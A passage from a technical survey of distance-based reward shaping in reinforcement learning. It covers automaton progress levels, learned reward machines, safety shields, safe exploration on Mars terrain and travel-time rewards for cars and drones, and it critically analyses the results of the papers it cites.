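An automaton doesn't record how many moves a transition takes. A transition that takes 1,000 moves counts the same as one that takes two, and the potential stays constant until the transition occurs. If the task has a single subgoal, such as "reach the office", the agent gets no guidance until it succeeds. The distances in *Planning for Potential* have the same weakness wherever one game transition stands for many moves.

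Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, measured the consequences. They use symbolic automata, whose transitions have numerical conditions such as "x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 4". The progress level η of a state is the length of its shortest path to acceptance. A method proposed in 2020 by Abolfazl Lavaei and colleagues turns this number into the potential

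Φ(q) = κ · (η(q) − η(start)) / (1 − η_max),

where κ is a constant chosen by the designer and η_max is one more than the largest finite level. Acceptance has potential 1. In the two-stage coffee task, the levels are 2 and 1 and η_max is 3, so the potential is 0 without coffee and κ/2 with it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared this potential with a reward given only at the end. They used four grid tasks, in which 10% of moves slipped sideways, and trained five agents per method:

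- **Reaching one region of a 6 × 6 grid within a deadline.** The progress level is 1 in every state from which success is still possible. The potential performed exactly like the reward at the end.
- **Visiting two regions again and again in a 4 × 4 grid.** The progress-level potential performed poorly, which Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute to misleading local maxima.
- **Visiting three distant regions in order in a 25 × 25 grid.** Neither method learned anything useful in 50,000 rounds of training.
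- **Choosing between two routes in a 16 × 16 grid.** The agent could visit A, B and D, or C and D. The second route has fewer subgoals, but obstacles make it much longer. The progress levels drew agents towards C, and they did worse than agents with no shaping.

### Adding a distance measured in the environment

To fix this, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose adding the distance from the agent to the nearest place that satisfies the next condition and an estimate of the remaining distance from each subgoal region to the next. The potential is the negative of this sum. If the automaton offers several routes, the program uses the smallest sum.

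In the three-region task, for example, the cell coordinates x and y run from 0 to 24, and distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves. Region A is the corner where x and y are both at least 22, B is where x ≥ 22 and y ≤ 3, and C is where x ≤ 3 and y ≥ 22. An agent at (10, 10) that has not yet visited any region is 12 + 12 = 24 moves from A.

The method measures the distance between two regions with the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point in either region lies from the other. It is 22 between A and B and 43 between B and C, so the potential is −(24 + 22 + 43) = −89. One step to the right raises the potential to −88, so with no discounting, as in this paper, the agent immediately receives a reward of 1. With progress levels, it would receive nothing until it reached A.

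Agents with this potential learned the three-region task relatively quickly and did much better than the progress-level agents in the two-route task. They were the fastest to find a fully reliable policy in the 6 × 6 grid.

The added distance ignores walls, however, so it can lead the agent into the same kind of corner as the straight-line potential did in the lava maze. A designer with a map can avoid this by running a breadth-first search over pairs of cells and automaton states. The office has only 216 pairs, and the search would also find which of the two coffee machines is on the shorter complete route. But the computation it needs again depends on the size of the environment.

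*Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) makes distance part of the reward. While the agent is heading for target a, it receives −d_a at each step, where d_a is its distance from a. When it arrives, the machine switches to the next target. This gives guidance at every step, but it isn't potential-based and can change the best policy. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the next target is 20 cells beyond the current one. An agent that stays one cell short of the current target loses 1 per step, which adds up to 10 after discounting. If it continues, it loses about 100 on the way to the next target. Unless the reward for finishing is large enough, the agent does better by staying where it is.

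*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) also requires the numerical variables of such machines to be discrete and bounded, because a continuous distance would need infinitely many automaton states. A robot with continuous coordinates would therefore have to round its distances.

### When half the task earns more than all of it

Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, correct the distances during training instead. They start with an automaton distance in which a transition is longer if fewer combinations of events trigger it. The agent earns a reward whenever it reduces this distance and is not penalized for taking time or for increasing the distance.

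Their example is a robot that has to collect an orange flag and a blue flag within 25 steps. Each flag reduces the distance by 1. One policy takes 10 steps to reach the blue flag and then runs out of time before reaching the orange one. Another reaches the orange flag after 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later. With γ = 0.9, the incomplete policy earns 0.9^9 ≈ 0.39 and the complete one earns 0.9^15 + 0.9^19 ≈ 0.34, so the best policy under this reward never finishes the task.

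Kwon and colleagues raise the distances of the states where the agent gets stuck. If they add 100, the second flag is worth 101, and the complete policy earns about 13.85, compared with 0.39 for the incomplete one. The exact shaping formula would have avoided the problem, because with a potential of zero at the end, both policies collect the same shaping total and only the complete one earns the real reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classifies a standalone revised reward like this as adaptive reward replacement, separate from shaping.

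In experiments with ten runs per method, the adaptive rewards generally did better than reward machines with potential-based shaping. The lead was clearest in impossible tasks, such as those where the office was blocked. The reward-machine agents failed to learn in these tasks, as the theorem predicts. If the real reward is always zero, every policy is equally good, and exact shaping doesn't change that. Kwon and colleagues scored the agents by how many subgoals they reached. A designer may well care about those subgoals, but then the real reward should include them.

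The adaptive method was outperformed in an office environment with unreliable moves. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the agent went to the nearest coffee machine even though this made the rest of the route longer. That choice would again result from counting subgoals without measuring the distances between them.

### Learning the automaton from experience

So far the designer has supplied the automaton. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also let a program learn it while the agent trains. The program records the events in each episode and checks whether the current automaton classifies them correctly. An episode is a counterexample if, for example, the agent completes the task but the automaton is not in its accepting state. A logic-programming system then searches for the smallest automaton that fits all the counterexamples so far, and the program recomputes the distances.

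The program learns no automaton until the agent has completed the task once, so the potential cannot guide exploration before the first success. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues reduce this problem by training on many random grids, some of which are easy enough to solve by chance.

The agent also has to make mistakes before the automaton can represent them. The final automaton for the coffee task relied on an average of 3 episodes in which the agent broke a decoration, and the automaton for visiting four places relied on 15. A learned automaton therefore cannot replace a shield, which requires the danger to be known beforehand.

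Every new automaton changes the potentials. One extra state raises |U|, and so every potential, by 1, even where the distance is the same. The old Q-values are then wrong, because the correct entries in a shaped task are the true values minus the potential. If the old states matched the new ones, the program could correct each entry by adding the old potential and subtracting the new one. But a state may have split in two or changed its meaning, so Furelos-Blanco and colleagues reset the whole Q-table. Shaping partly compensates for the lost learning, because the agents explored more effectively and found counterexamples earlier, which meant fewer resets late in training.

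Learning the automaton can take much longer than searching it. The average total learning time was 0.4 seconds for the coffee task and 163 seconds for visiting four places. For a crafting task with five subgoals and eight automaton states, it was 6,179 seconds, excluding the 9 of 20 runs that exceeded a two-hour limit. *FORM* (2025) still describes learning as quickly becoming infeasible as the number of states or events grows.

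*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) still uses the shortest-path potential, but for agents whose sensors make mistakes. The agent keeps a probability for each automaton state and uses these probabilities to compute a weighted average of |U| − d, which is its potential. Suppose the state for having no coffee had probability 1, and the states for having coffee and having finished now have probability 0.5 each. The potential rises from 3 to 3.5, and with γ = 0.9 the shaping reward is 0.9 · 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

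Their coffee automaton has the same shortcut as the one from 2020, with the same result. In one of their examples, a sensor reading raises the probability that the agent has coffee from almost zero to 65%. This earns no bonus under the shortest-path distance, because the states with and without coffee both have potential 3. Under the longest-path distance, the bonus would be about 0.62 with γ = 0.99, compared with 0.97 if the agent were certain it had coffee.

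Sensor errors also make it harder to recognise a counterexample. Parac and colleagues therefore learn a new automaton only when the average mismatch between the agent's beliefs and the actual outcomes exceeds a threshold, and they keep the old one if the new one does not fit better. After a change, the agent relearns its policy from scratch, as in the 2020 work.

In the coffee task, the agents of Parac and colleagues learned to deliver reliably even when the coffee sensor was only 80% accurate. They matched agents that had the correct automaton from the start, but took longer. The earlier method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues did much worse with noise. Parac and colleagues also report that a separate test supported the use of shaping.

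Using a large number for infinite distance is riskier when the agent is unsure. If the number is 10^6, wrongly assigning a 0.01% probability to a decoration being broken lowers the potential by 100, far more than any reward for progress. The main office experiments would not reveal this, because the only noisy sensors were those for the first objects the agent had to find. A modest finite distance, as for dead ends in a safety game, would avoid the problem.

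## Distances to a safe set: recovery shielding and unknown terrain

All the potentials so far measure the distance to a goal. Some safety rules also require that the robot can return to safety. For example, a rule may let a robot enter a hazardous area as long as it gets out within ten steps. Once the robot is inside, its distance to safety matters most.

### A backup policy for forbidden patterns

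*RECREG*, by Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli, describes a shield that trains two policies side by side. The task policy is trained to earn reward, while the backup policy is trained only to make a violation as unlikely as possible.

One of their test rules applies to a grid with bombs. If the agent steps on a bomb, it must reach a cell marked M and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. Whether a move breaks this rule depends on earlier moves, so an automaton tracks the agent's history and detects forbidden patterns. Its accepting state corresponds to the error state of a safety game, so reaching it means failure, not success as in the task automata.

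As with reward machines, the learner receives both the agent's cell and the automaton's state as input. The 15 × 15 cells and 22 automaton states form 4,950 pairs, and the agent has to avoid those that contain the accepting state.

Before each step, the shield estimates the probability that the agent will ever break the rule if it takes the proposed action now and follows the backup policy afterward. If this probability is below a threshold ε_t, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

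The thresholds for all steps must add up to no more than ε, the total risk the designer accepts. With ε = 1% and 250 steps, equal shares allow a risk of only 0.004% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli consider this too cautious and suggest keeping a running budget. At each step, they subtract only the risk of a violation on the very next step, because subtracting all future risk each time would count the same danger repeatedly.

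The safety proof holds for any task policy, but it requires correct probabilities and a backup policy that is safe enough at the start. In the exact mode, the program is given the transition probabilities and computes everything before training. The model-based mode estimates the probabilities by counting transitions, and the model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly, much as Q-learning learns an action's value. In these two modes, the guarantee holds only once the estimates are good, and the agent may have to break the rule to get good estimates.

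In the task with the ten-step rule, an ordinary Q-learner received a reward of 32.7 per episode but broke the rule in nearly every episode. Model-free RECREG received 26.5 and kept the rule in 97.9% of episodes at the end of training, slightly below the 99% target in the results table. In a small Pacman game with 8,124 states, its rate was only 89.4%, against the same target. The exact mode reached 99.7% in both tasks.

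### Away from danger or back to the start

The backup policy learns from a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 for everything else. Early in training this gives as little guidance as a reward that comes only at the goal. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore tested potential-based shaping of the cost:

C' = C + γv(q') − v(q).

Here v is a number for each automaton state, and q and q' are the automaton states before and after the step. The agent tries to keep costs low, so it is worse off when v rises. In terms of reward, the potential is Φ = −v. They tried two ways of choosing v:

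- **Automated shaping** runs value iteration on the automaton, as *Reward Machines* does. The closer a state is to a violation, the higher its v.
- **Cycle-based shaping** uses a breadth-first search to find the shortest path from each automaton state back to the initial one. The length of this path is v.

Cycle-based shaping is thus a shortest-path potential whose goal is the automaton's initial state, where no danger is pending. Automated shaping measures the agent's distance to failure, which is different from its distance to recovery.

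A version of the bomb rule with a three-step limit shows the difference. The automated values below assume that a violation counts as 1 and value iteration uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| Automaton state | Automated v | Cycle-based v |
|---|---|---|
| No bomb touched (initial state) | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 steps left, not on M | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 steps left, not on M | 1 | 2 |
| 2 steps left, on M | 1 | 1 |
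| 1 step left, on M | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent has three steps left and can step onto M. With automated shaping, v rises from 0.9 to 1 whether or not it does. In both cases, one wrong move would then make it too late to spend two steps on M, so the automaton is one transition from failure. With cycle-based shaping, v falls from 2 to 1 if the agent steps onto M and stays at 2 if it doesn't. A limit of ten steps changes little, because v under automated shaping still depends on the time left and hardly on whether the agent has begun its stay on M.

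Neither version helps the agent find M, since neither measures distance in the grid.

The experiment used the 15 × 15 grid, where one action in ten is replaced by a random one. The agent earns 1 for each coloured cell it enters and then continues from a random starting cell. The appendix calls the tested rule "Property 2" but gives its automaton 22 states, which matches the ten-step rule, Property 3 in the paper's list. Property 2 in that list only requires the agent to stay on a bomb for one more step, and its automaton has 4 states.

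Automated shaping caused the failures mentioned after the chatbot experiment. Model-free RECREG settled on a suboptimal policy, while QL-λ, a plain Q-learner that subtracts λ times the cost from its reward, stayed safe but earned no reward. Cycle-based shaping made RECREG's learning more stable and led to the best policy. It also improved both the safety and the reward of QL-λ. This evidence is suggestive at best because it consists of learning curves from a single environment.

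Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse of QL-λ to the delicate balance between reward and penalty. The bonus for standing still, also seen in the lava maze, may have contributed. Under automated shaping, the agent stays in a state with positive v while nothing happens and receives λ(1 − γ)v per step. With λ = 10, γ = 0.99 and the v of 0.81 from the table, this bonus is 0.081 per step. Cycle-based shaping gives no bonus while nothing happens, because v is 0 in the initial state. RECREG's task policy receives no shaping, which would explain why automated shaping harmed RECREG less.

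The printed formula also has a flaw that affects both versions. It multiplies v(q') by γ, but the backup policy doesn't discount costs before a violation, so that late violations count as much as early ones. The matching shaping term would be v(q') − v(q). Including γ adds −(1 − γ)v(q') to the cost at every step, so the backup policy can slightly lower its total cost by staying where v is high, which is where the danger is. A ten-step limit leaves little time for this, but a rule without a deadline would not prevent it. The cycle-based v is also infinite after a violation, so a program needs to use a finite value instead, as it does for dead ends.

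### Steps or probabilities

Counting steps ignores how likely each step is to go wrong. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states. Everywhere else,

β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s') β(s'),

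where P(s, a, s') is the probability that action a leads from s to s'. A program can solve this by value iteration before training, provided that it knows the probabilities that matter for safety.

On a narrow bridge over lava, the first cell is next to the safe bank and the second is one step further out. Any action on the bridge, including standing still, ends in the lava 2% of the time. Value iteration starts with β = 0 for both cells, and after one pass both have β = 0.02. The second pass gives the second cell 0.02 + 0.98 · 0.02 = 0.0396, and nothing changes after that. Both cells are one step from the lava, so the number of steps to a violation does not distinguish them. The number of steps back to the bank ranks them correctly, but only because every step is equally risky.

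The example also shows why stopping value iteration early is dangerous. After one pass the second cell seems to have a risk of 2%, so a shield with a limit of 3% would let the agent enter it. Ordinary value iteration approaches the true risk from below. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound for the shield to use and stops when the two bounds are close.

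Their shield gives the agent a safety level, the amount of risk it may still take, instead of a fixed limit on each step. With each action, the agent also chooses a level for every state that might come next. The average of these levels, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the computed bound for that state. An agent with a level of 5% whose next action leads to one of two states with equal probability could assign them 2% and 8%. This lets the agent save its risk for the places where taking it is useful.

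They trained PPO agents with this shield in six environments. The agents stayed within the limit throughout training, and their reward in the grid worlds was close to the maximum. The shielded agents learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded ones, and much more slowly where the safe route was a long detour. In a Pacman game, the safety model left out the coins, but the program still computed β for more than 100,000 states.

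*RECREG* reports higher average returns for its exact mode than for this shield on all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 with the ten-step rule. The paper attributes this to the probabilistic shield's more complicated choice of actions. But that shield used PPO while RECREG used a Q-table, so some of the gap may come from the learning algorithm.

Anyone who can compute β can read off the safest action in each state and does not need to learn a backup policy, although −β would be an almost perfect potential for learning one. The distance back to the initial automaton state is useful when the probabilities are unknown, because the search uses only the automaton.

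### Certifying terrain by measuring it

In both methods the program can tell whether a state is unsafe, but a Mars rover may have to measure a slope to find out whether it is too steep, and it can't test the slope by driving onto it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this problem with an algorithm called GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration). The agent knows where each move leads but not the safety value of each place, which must be at least 0 for the place to be safe. It starts in a small set of places known to be safe and can take noisy measurements of the safety value.

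GoOSE models the safety values with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that uses the measurements to predict the value everywhere else, with a confidence interval that gets wider farther from the measured places. From these intervals the program derives two maps:

- The **pessimistic set** contains the places that are safe even if the unknown values are as bad as the intervals allow. The agent must also be able to reach each of them and return without leaving the set. It may go only to these places.
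- The **optimistic set** contains the places that might still turn out to be safe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) uses the same two sets but chooses measurements differently. A small grid illustrates the difference. The numbers are confidence intervals for each cell's safety value, which differs by at most 5 between neighbouring cells. The rover can move up, down, left and right.

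| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to 7 | ? | ? | goal |
| B | 1 to 2 (rover) | −4 to −1 | ? | ? |
| C | 0 to 7 | ? | ? | ? |

The three cells in column 1 are certainly safe, and B2 is certainly unsafe. The rest are unknown. To certify a neighbouring cell, the rover needs a cell whose value is at least 5, and so far no lower bound is that high. One round of GoOSE then goes like this:

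1. The program searches backwards from the goal through every cell that might be safe. A3 is 1 step from the goal, A2 is 2 steps away and C2 is 4.
2. It looks for the uncertified cell closest to the goal that a measurement in a safe cell could certify. A3 is too far from column 1, because even a value of 7 at A1 would guarantee only 7 − 10 = −3 there. A2 is possible, since 7 − 5 = 2.
3. The rover drives to A1 and measures. Suppose the interval narrows to between 6 and 7. The value at A2 must then be at least 1, so A2 joins the pessimistic set.
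4. The program updates both sets and searches again.

The ranking in step 2 is a shortest-path potential, but GoOSE uses it to decide where to measure and never adds it to a reward.

When the task is to find a low-cost route from a start to a goal, Turchetta and colleagues also count the cost of reaching the cell from the start through certified places. They add this to κ times the cost of the remaining path to the goal through places that may be safe. A κ above 1 favours cells near the goal, which helps the agent find a first route sooner.

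Wachi and Sui's agent would send the rover to C1. Among the safe cells that might certify a new one, it chooses the cell with the widest interval, which is 7 at C1 and 5 at A1. It then takes the shortest path there through certified cells and measures along the way. In this grid, that path leads away from the goal, but their agent has no goal cell because the rewards are unknown too. It first expands the safe region and then looks for the best rewards inside it.

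Mapping the whole safe region can take a very long time, so Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping early. The program assumes that rewards are as low as the data allow inside the certified region, and as high as the data allow in uncertified places that may be safe. If the best policy under these assumptions still stays inside the certified region, there is no need to certify anything outside it, and the mapping can stop.

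### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, GoOSE never visits an unsafe place. They also show that it needs only a limited number of measurements. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The starting places are truly safe, and the agent can travel between them without leaving them.
- Moves always succeed, and the agent knows where they lead.
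- The safety value changes smoothly, and the designer knows a limit on how fast it can change.
- Large measurement errors are rare.

The third assumption is the hardest to check. If a cliff is steeper than the limit, the program can certify a cell beyond the edge as safe. In the small grid, the program certifies A2 with a limit of 5, but if neighbouring cells could differ by 8, A2 might have a value of −2.

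The bound on the number of measurements grows with the size of the region that the agent can safely reach, and it grows at least as fast as 1/ε² as the allowed error ε shrinks. Wachi and Sui's bound counts time steps instead, and is also multiplied by the number of steps the agent may need to get from one state to another. In a large region, driving between measurements can take far longer than measuring.

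The experiments do not meet all the conditions of the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues set the intervals at three standard deviations, narrower than the proof requires, to speed up exploration. If the statistical model is right, such an interval contains the true value of a single place about 99.7% of the time, but the theorem requires intervals that hold for all places and rounds at once. Turchetta and colleagues also certify places directly from the intervals, because the limit on how fast the value changes is hard to estimate in practice. Wachi and Sui likewise use fixed interval widths in their synthetic experiment.

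### Fewer measurements, longer drives

Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on real elevation maps of 16 sites on Mars. Each map was a grid of 100 to 150 cells per side, with cells 10 metres apart. The simulated rover had to find a route between two points without crossing a slope steeper than 25 degrees, 5 degrees below the steepest that NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover can climb. For each site, they used 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations to help tune the model beforehand. A real mission might get such measurements from satellite images.

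They compared GoOSE with two earlier methods. SMDP explores the whole safe region regardless of the goal. SEO takes the goal into account but may fail to find a route even when one exists. The table gives averages over 64 pairs of points, as a percentage of SMDP's figure.

| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first route | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the path driven while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
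| Computing time per round | 37.8% | 518% |

Searching for the goal is clearly more efficient than mapping everything. GoOSE needed less than a third of the measurements, and each round was faster despite the extra search. Assuming one round per measurement, GoOSE's total computing time was about 11% of SMDP's, while SEO's was about twice SMDP's.

SEO's exploration path, however, had a cost about 18 times lower than GoOSE's. GoOSE chooses the most useful measurement regardless of distance, so the rover may drive back and forth across the map. For a rover with a limited battery, SEO might be the better choice even without a guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues suggest lowering the priority of cells far from the agent, which would be an easy change, but the experiment did not include it.

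The results in 800 artificial worlds of 20 to 90 cells per side were similar. GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SMDP, and SEO's exploration path again had the lower cost.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that moves always succeed. Its rover may skid, with known probabilities. The safe set still grows in rounds, but each round needs more checks. The program first finds the cells whose safety value is acceptable. It then keeps only those from which the rover is guaranteed a way back to the starting set, and finally only those the rover can reach without risking a skid into a cell the program has ruled out. A flat cell beside a cliff may therefore fail the test.

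### One search or many

In the bomb task, the automaton is fixed, so one breadth-first search before training is enough. Value iteration on a known safety model also needs to run only once, before training. On unknown terrain, any measurement can change the map and all the distances that depend on it.

In the small grid, the rover's shortest possible route to the goal at first runs through A1, A2 and A3 and has 4 steps. If later measurements show that A3 is too steep, the only remaining routes run through C1 and C2, and the shortest has 6 steps. The best cell to certify is then C2, previously the last choice, instead of A2, which is now useless.

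If the confidence intervals are correct, new measurements can only add places to the pessimistic set and remove them from the optimistic set. The shortest route through certified places therefore never gets longer, and the shortest route through places that may be safe never gets shorter. In the example, the first length starts out infinite and the second starts at 4. Once the two lengths are equal, the agent has found the shortest safe route and can stop measuring, which can happen well before it has mapped the whole region.

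The changes would cause trouble for a designer who used these distances for shaping while the safe set was still growing, because every new map would change the potential. Changing c during training causes the same problem in planning for potential. The two stages used by Wachi and Sui could avoid this, since their safe region is fixed by the time the agent turns to rewards. If the agent then had a goal to reach, a single backward search through the certified region would provide a potential for the rest of training.

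## Travel-time maps for cars and drones

The distances so far count steps between separate states. A car or drone moves continuously, and its position alone doesn't determine how soon it can reach the goal, because it may be facing the wrong way or going too fast to turn. For such vehicles, a time-to-reach function τ(s) can replace the step count. It gives the least time the vehicle needs to get from state s to the goal, where s includes position, heading and sometimes speed. The shortest-path potential then becomes Φ(s) = −τ(s).

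Suppose a car drives at 1 m/s, cannot reverse and has a minimum turning radius of 1 m. The goal is 2 m directly behind it, and the car may arrive facing any direction. Its fastest route is to turn through 233 degrees and then drive straight for 2 m.

| Time since start | Straight-line distance | Remaining travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | 6.1 s |
| 2.0 s | 3.2 m | 4.0 s |
| 4.1 s | 2.0 m | 2.0 s |
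| 6.1 s | 0 m | 0 s |

A straight-line potential penalizes the car during the first two seconds of the best route. After 4.1 seconds the car has completed two thirds of the journey, but its straight-line distance to the goal is the same as at the start. The remaining travel time falls by one second every second along this route.

### One moment later, one moment closer

In a breadth-first search, a state at distance 5 has a neighbour at distance 4 and none at distance 3. The same is true of travel time, with a short time interval δ in place of a step.

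Let f(s, a) be the rate at which the state changes when the vehicle applies control a. After the time δ, the state is about s + δf(s, a). On the fastest route, the remaining time has then fallen by exactly δ, and no other control can make it fall further:

min over a of τ(s + δf(s, a)) = τ(s) − δ.

For small δ, the change in τ is about δ∇τ(s) · f(s, a), where the gradient ∇τ(s) lists how fast τ changes with each state variable. Subtracting τ(s) from both sides and dividing by δ gives

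min over a of ∇τ(s) · f(s, a) = −1,

with τ = 0 at the goal. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for travel time.

A simple car has position (x, y), heading θ and constant speed v, and its steering sets a turn rate between −ω_max and ω_max. The equation becomes

v cos θ · ∂τ/∂x + v sin θ · ∂τ/∂y − ω_max |∂τ/∂θ| = −1.

The term with ω_max comes from choosing the best turn rate. Wherever a change of heading would reduce τ, the car should turn as sharply as it can.

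If the goal is directly behind the car, turning left and turning right take equally long. The function τ has a crease at such states, so it has no gradient there. Mathematicians therefore use a generalized solution, called the viscosity solution, which still equals the least travel time.

Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, describe a program that solves the equation on a grid of states:

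1. Set τ to 0 at the goal and to 100 everywhere else.
2. At each grid point, estimate the gradient from the neighbouring points and find the best control.
3. Compute a new value of τ from the equation, and keep it if it is lower than the old one.
4. Sweep through the grid again, starting from a different corner, until the values stop changing.

The starting value has to exceed every real travel time, because the program only lowers it. Changing the sweep direction speeds up the calculation, because a sweep outward from the goal can carry correct values across many points in one pass. Each update also mixes in an average of neighbouring values, which keeps the calculation stable but slightly blurs creases.

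The equation can include a disturbance such as wind. If the wind always pushes in the direction that delays arrival most, τ becomes a worst-case distance, measured in seconds instead of moves.

### Travel time as a reward

*TTR-Based Reward for Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Model Priors* (Lyu and Chen, 2019) uses such a function to train two simulated robots. The car has 13 state variables, including eight laser measurements of the distance to nearby obstacles. Equations for how the laser readings change are hard to write, so Lyu and Chen computed τ for a model with only the position and heading. The solver took 5 seconds.

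Their other robot is a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. Its model has six variables: two coordinates, two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change. They split this model into smaller subsystems and computed an approximate τ in 90 seconds. For both robots, the learning agent still received all the variables, including the laser readings.

The agent receives a reward of −τ(s) in ordinary states, 1,000 at the goal and −400 for a collision. Lyu and Chen compared this with two other rewards with the same goal and collision values. In ordinary states, the sparse reward is 0, and the distance reward is minus the sum of the straight-line distance and the weighted error in the angle. They tested four weights for the angle error. They trained agents with three standard algorithms, DDPG, TRPO and PPO, and averaged five runs for each result.

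When the car learned from travel times, its success rate was mostly above 90% under all three algorithms. It did poorly with the sparse reward under PPO and with the distance reward under DDPG. The quadrotor's success rate with travel times was also above 90% under every algorithm. With the sparse and distance rewards, it did relatively well under TRPO but very poorly under DDPG.

Lyu and Chen say the quadrotor reached 90% after 3 iterations, or about 90,000 time steps. Elsewhere they say it was still learning between iterations 20 and 40, so either one number is a misprint or the two passages count iterations differently. The consistency across algorithms is better evidence than the exact learning speed.

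They also mention that a designer could extend τ to account for obstacles, which implies that the tested version left them out. If so, the advantage came from modelling how the vehicle moves. A fixed weight on the angle can't reproduce this, because the time needed to turn around depends on where the goal is. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of modelling movement, because using seconds instead of metres also changes the size of the reward.

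This method uses −τ as the reward itself, not as a potential, so the theorem that shaping preserves the best policy does not apply. If τ is exact, the fastest route to the goal still scores higher than any slower one, because no route can reduce τ by more than one second per second. But crashing can score higher than reaching the goal. For example, a car that acts once per second and is 60 seconds from the goal receives −59, −58 and so on down to −1 on the fastest route, then 1,000 at the goal. Its undiscounted total is −770, whereas if it is beside an obstacle and hits it, it receives −400.

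If −τ were used as a potential instead, the goal would keep its full advantage of 1,400. The routes in Lyu and Chen's tasks were probably too short for the problem to arise. But their method does not prevent collisions during training. The agent learns to avoid obstacles by hitting them and receiving the penalty.

### Dijkstra distances at high speed

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite simplification, using a distance that accounts for obstacles but ignores speed and heading.

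For each training scene, they precompute a three-dimensional grid of distances to the goal with Dijkstra's algorithm. This works like breadth-first search but allows steps of different lengths, always continuing from the unfinished cell with the smallest distance. The drone is usually between grid points, so the program interpolates between the surrounding values. If V is the interpolated distance, the navigation reward for a step is

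λ · clamp(V_before − V_after, −C, C),

where λ sets the size of the reward and the clamp cuts off anything outside the range from −C to C.

Like potential-based shaping, this reward penalizes the drone for moving away, but it leaves out the discount factor. The drone acts 100 times per second, so with γ = 0.99, for example, it would keep 63% of the discounted reward for advancing a metre if it drifted back a second later. The clamp also lets a drone retreat so fast that it is penalized for only part of the distance, then advance slowly for the full reward. Neither effect seems to have harmed training, but the shaping theorem doesn't cover this reward.

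Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with PPO, using 1,000 simulated drones at once in 16 scenes. The policy receives as input images from a depth camera, the drone's motion and the direction of the goal, but not the map. Unlike the agents in the lava maze, it has a memory.

They added two safety measures. One is a reward term that penalizes the drone for approaching an obstacle too fast for its distance. The other is a filter that checks each command against the nearest obstacle in the depth image. If the command breaks a braking condition, the filter replaces it with the closest acceleration that satisfies the condition. The filter takes about 0.09 milliseconds on average and intervened in 13% of control steps in complex simulated scenes.

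The filter resembles a shield that replaces unsafe actions, but it operates only after training. During training, the drones can crash in simulation any number of times. The distance map therefore speeds up learning here but does not guarantee safe exploration.

The table gives the success rate at four target speeds. Each figure comes from 400 flights, 50 in each of eight unfamiliar scenes.

| Training reward and filter | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
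|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 51.75% | 35.00% | 21.25% | 0% |
| Dijkstra distance | 62.25% | 67.75% | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| Dijkstra distance and safety reward | 84.50% | 94.00% | 52.25% | 37.25% |
| The same, with the filter | 88.75% | 100% | 75.00% | 47.50% |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite the 0% and 43.75% results at 9 m/s as part of the earlier evidence for measuring distance around obstacles. If the straight-line reward is also given for progress, as the description suggests, the two rewards differ only in how they measure distance. In that case, the comparison is informative despite the missing discount factor.

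The gap is far too large to be due to chance in the test flights. It could still partly reflect chance in training, since the table doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. A rate of exactly 0% might mean that training at that speed failed completely, as some runs did in the lava maze. The results at lower speeds are more convincing because the Dijkstra distance did better at all of them, and its lead grew from about 10 percentage points at 3 m/s to 35 at 7 m/s.

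At 9 m/s, the full system did only 3.75 points better than the Dijkstra distance alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The safety reward seems to have hurt performance at this speed, and the filter seems to have made up for it. Zhang and colleagues explain that a fast drone's inertia makes safety margins very sensitive to small control errors, and that it is hard to learn to avoid these errors from rewards. More than half the flights failed even with the filter. The table doesn't separate collisions from drones that got stuck, so we can't tell from it how often the filter failed to prevent a crash. The filter's guarantee requires the camera to see the right obstacle and the motors to be strong enough to carry out the correction.

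### A map that slows down near walls

A shortest route often passes as close to obstacles as possible, which is a bad model for a drone. Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, instead compute a travel time with a speed limit F that drops near walls. If the drone can fly in any direction, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation reduces to

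|∇τ| · F = 1,

which is known as the Eikonal equation. Where the speed limit is low, the travel time rises steeply. A 4-metre gap with a limit of 0.25 m/s takes 16 seconds, so a 10-metre detour at 1 m/s is better.

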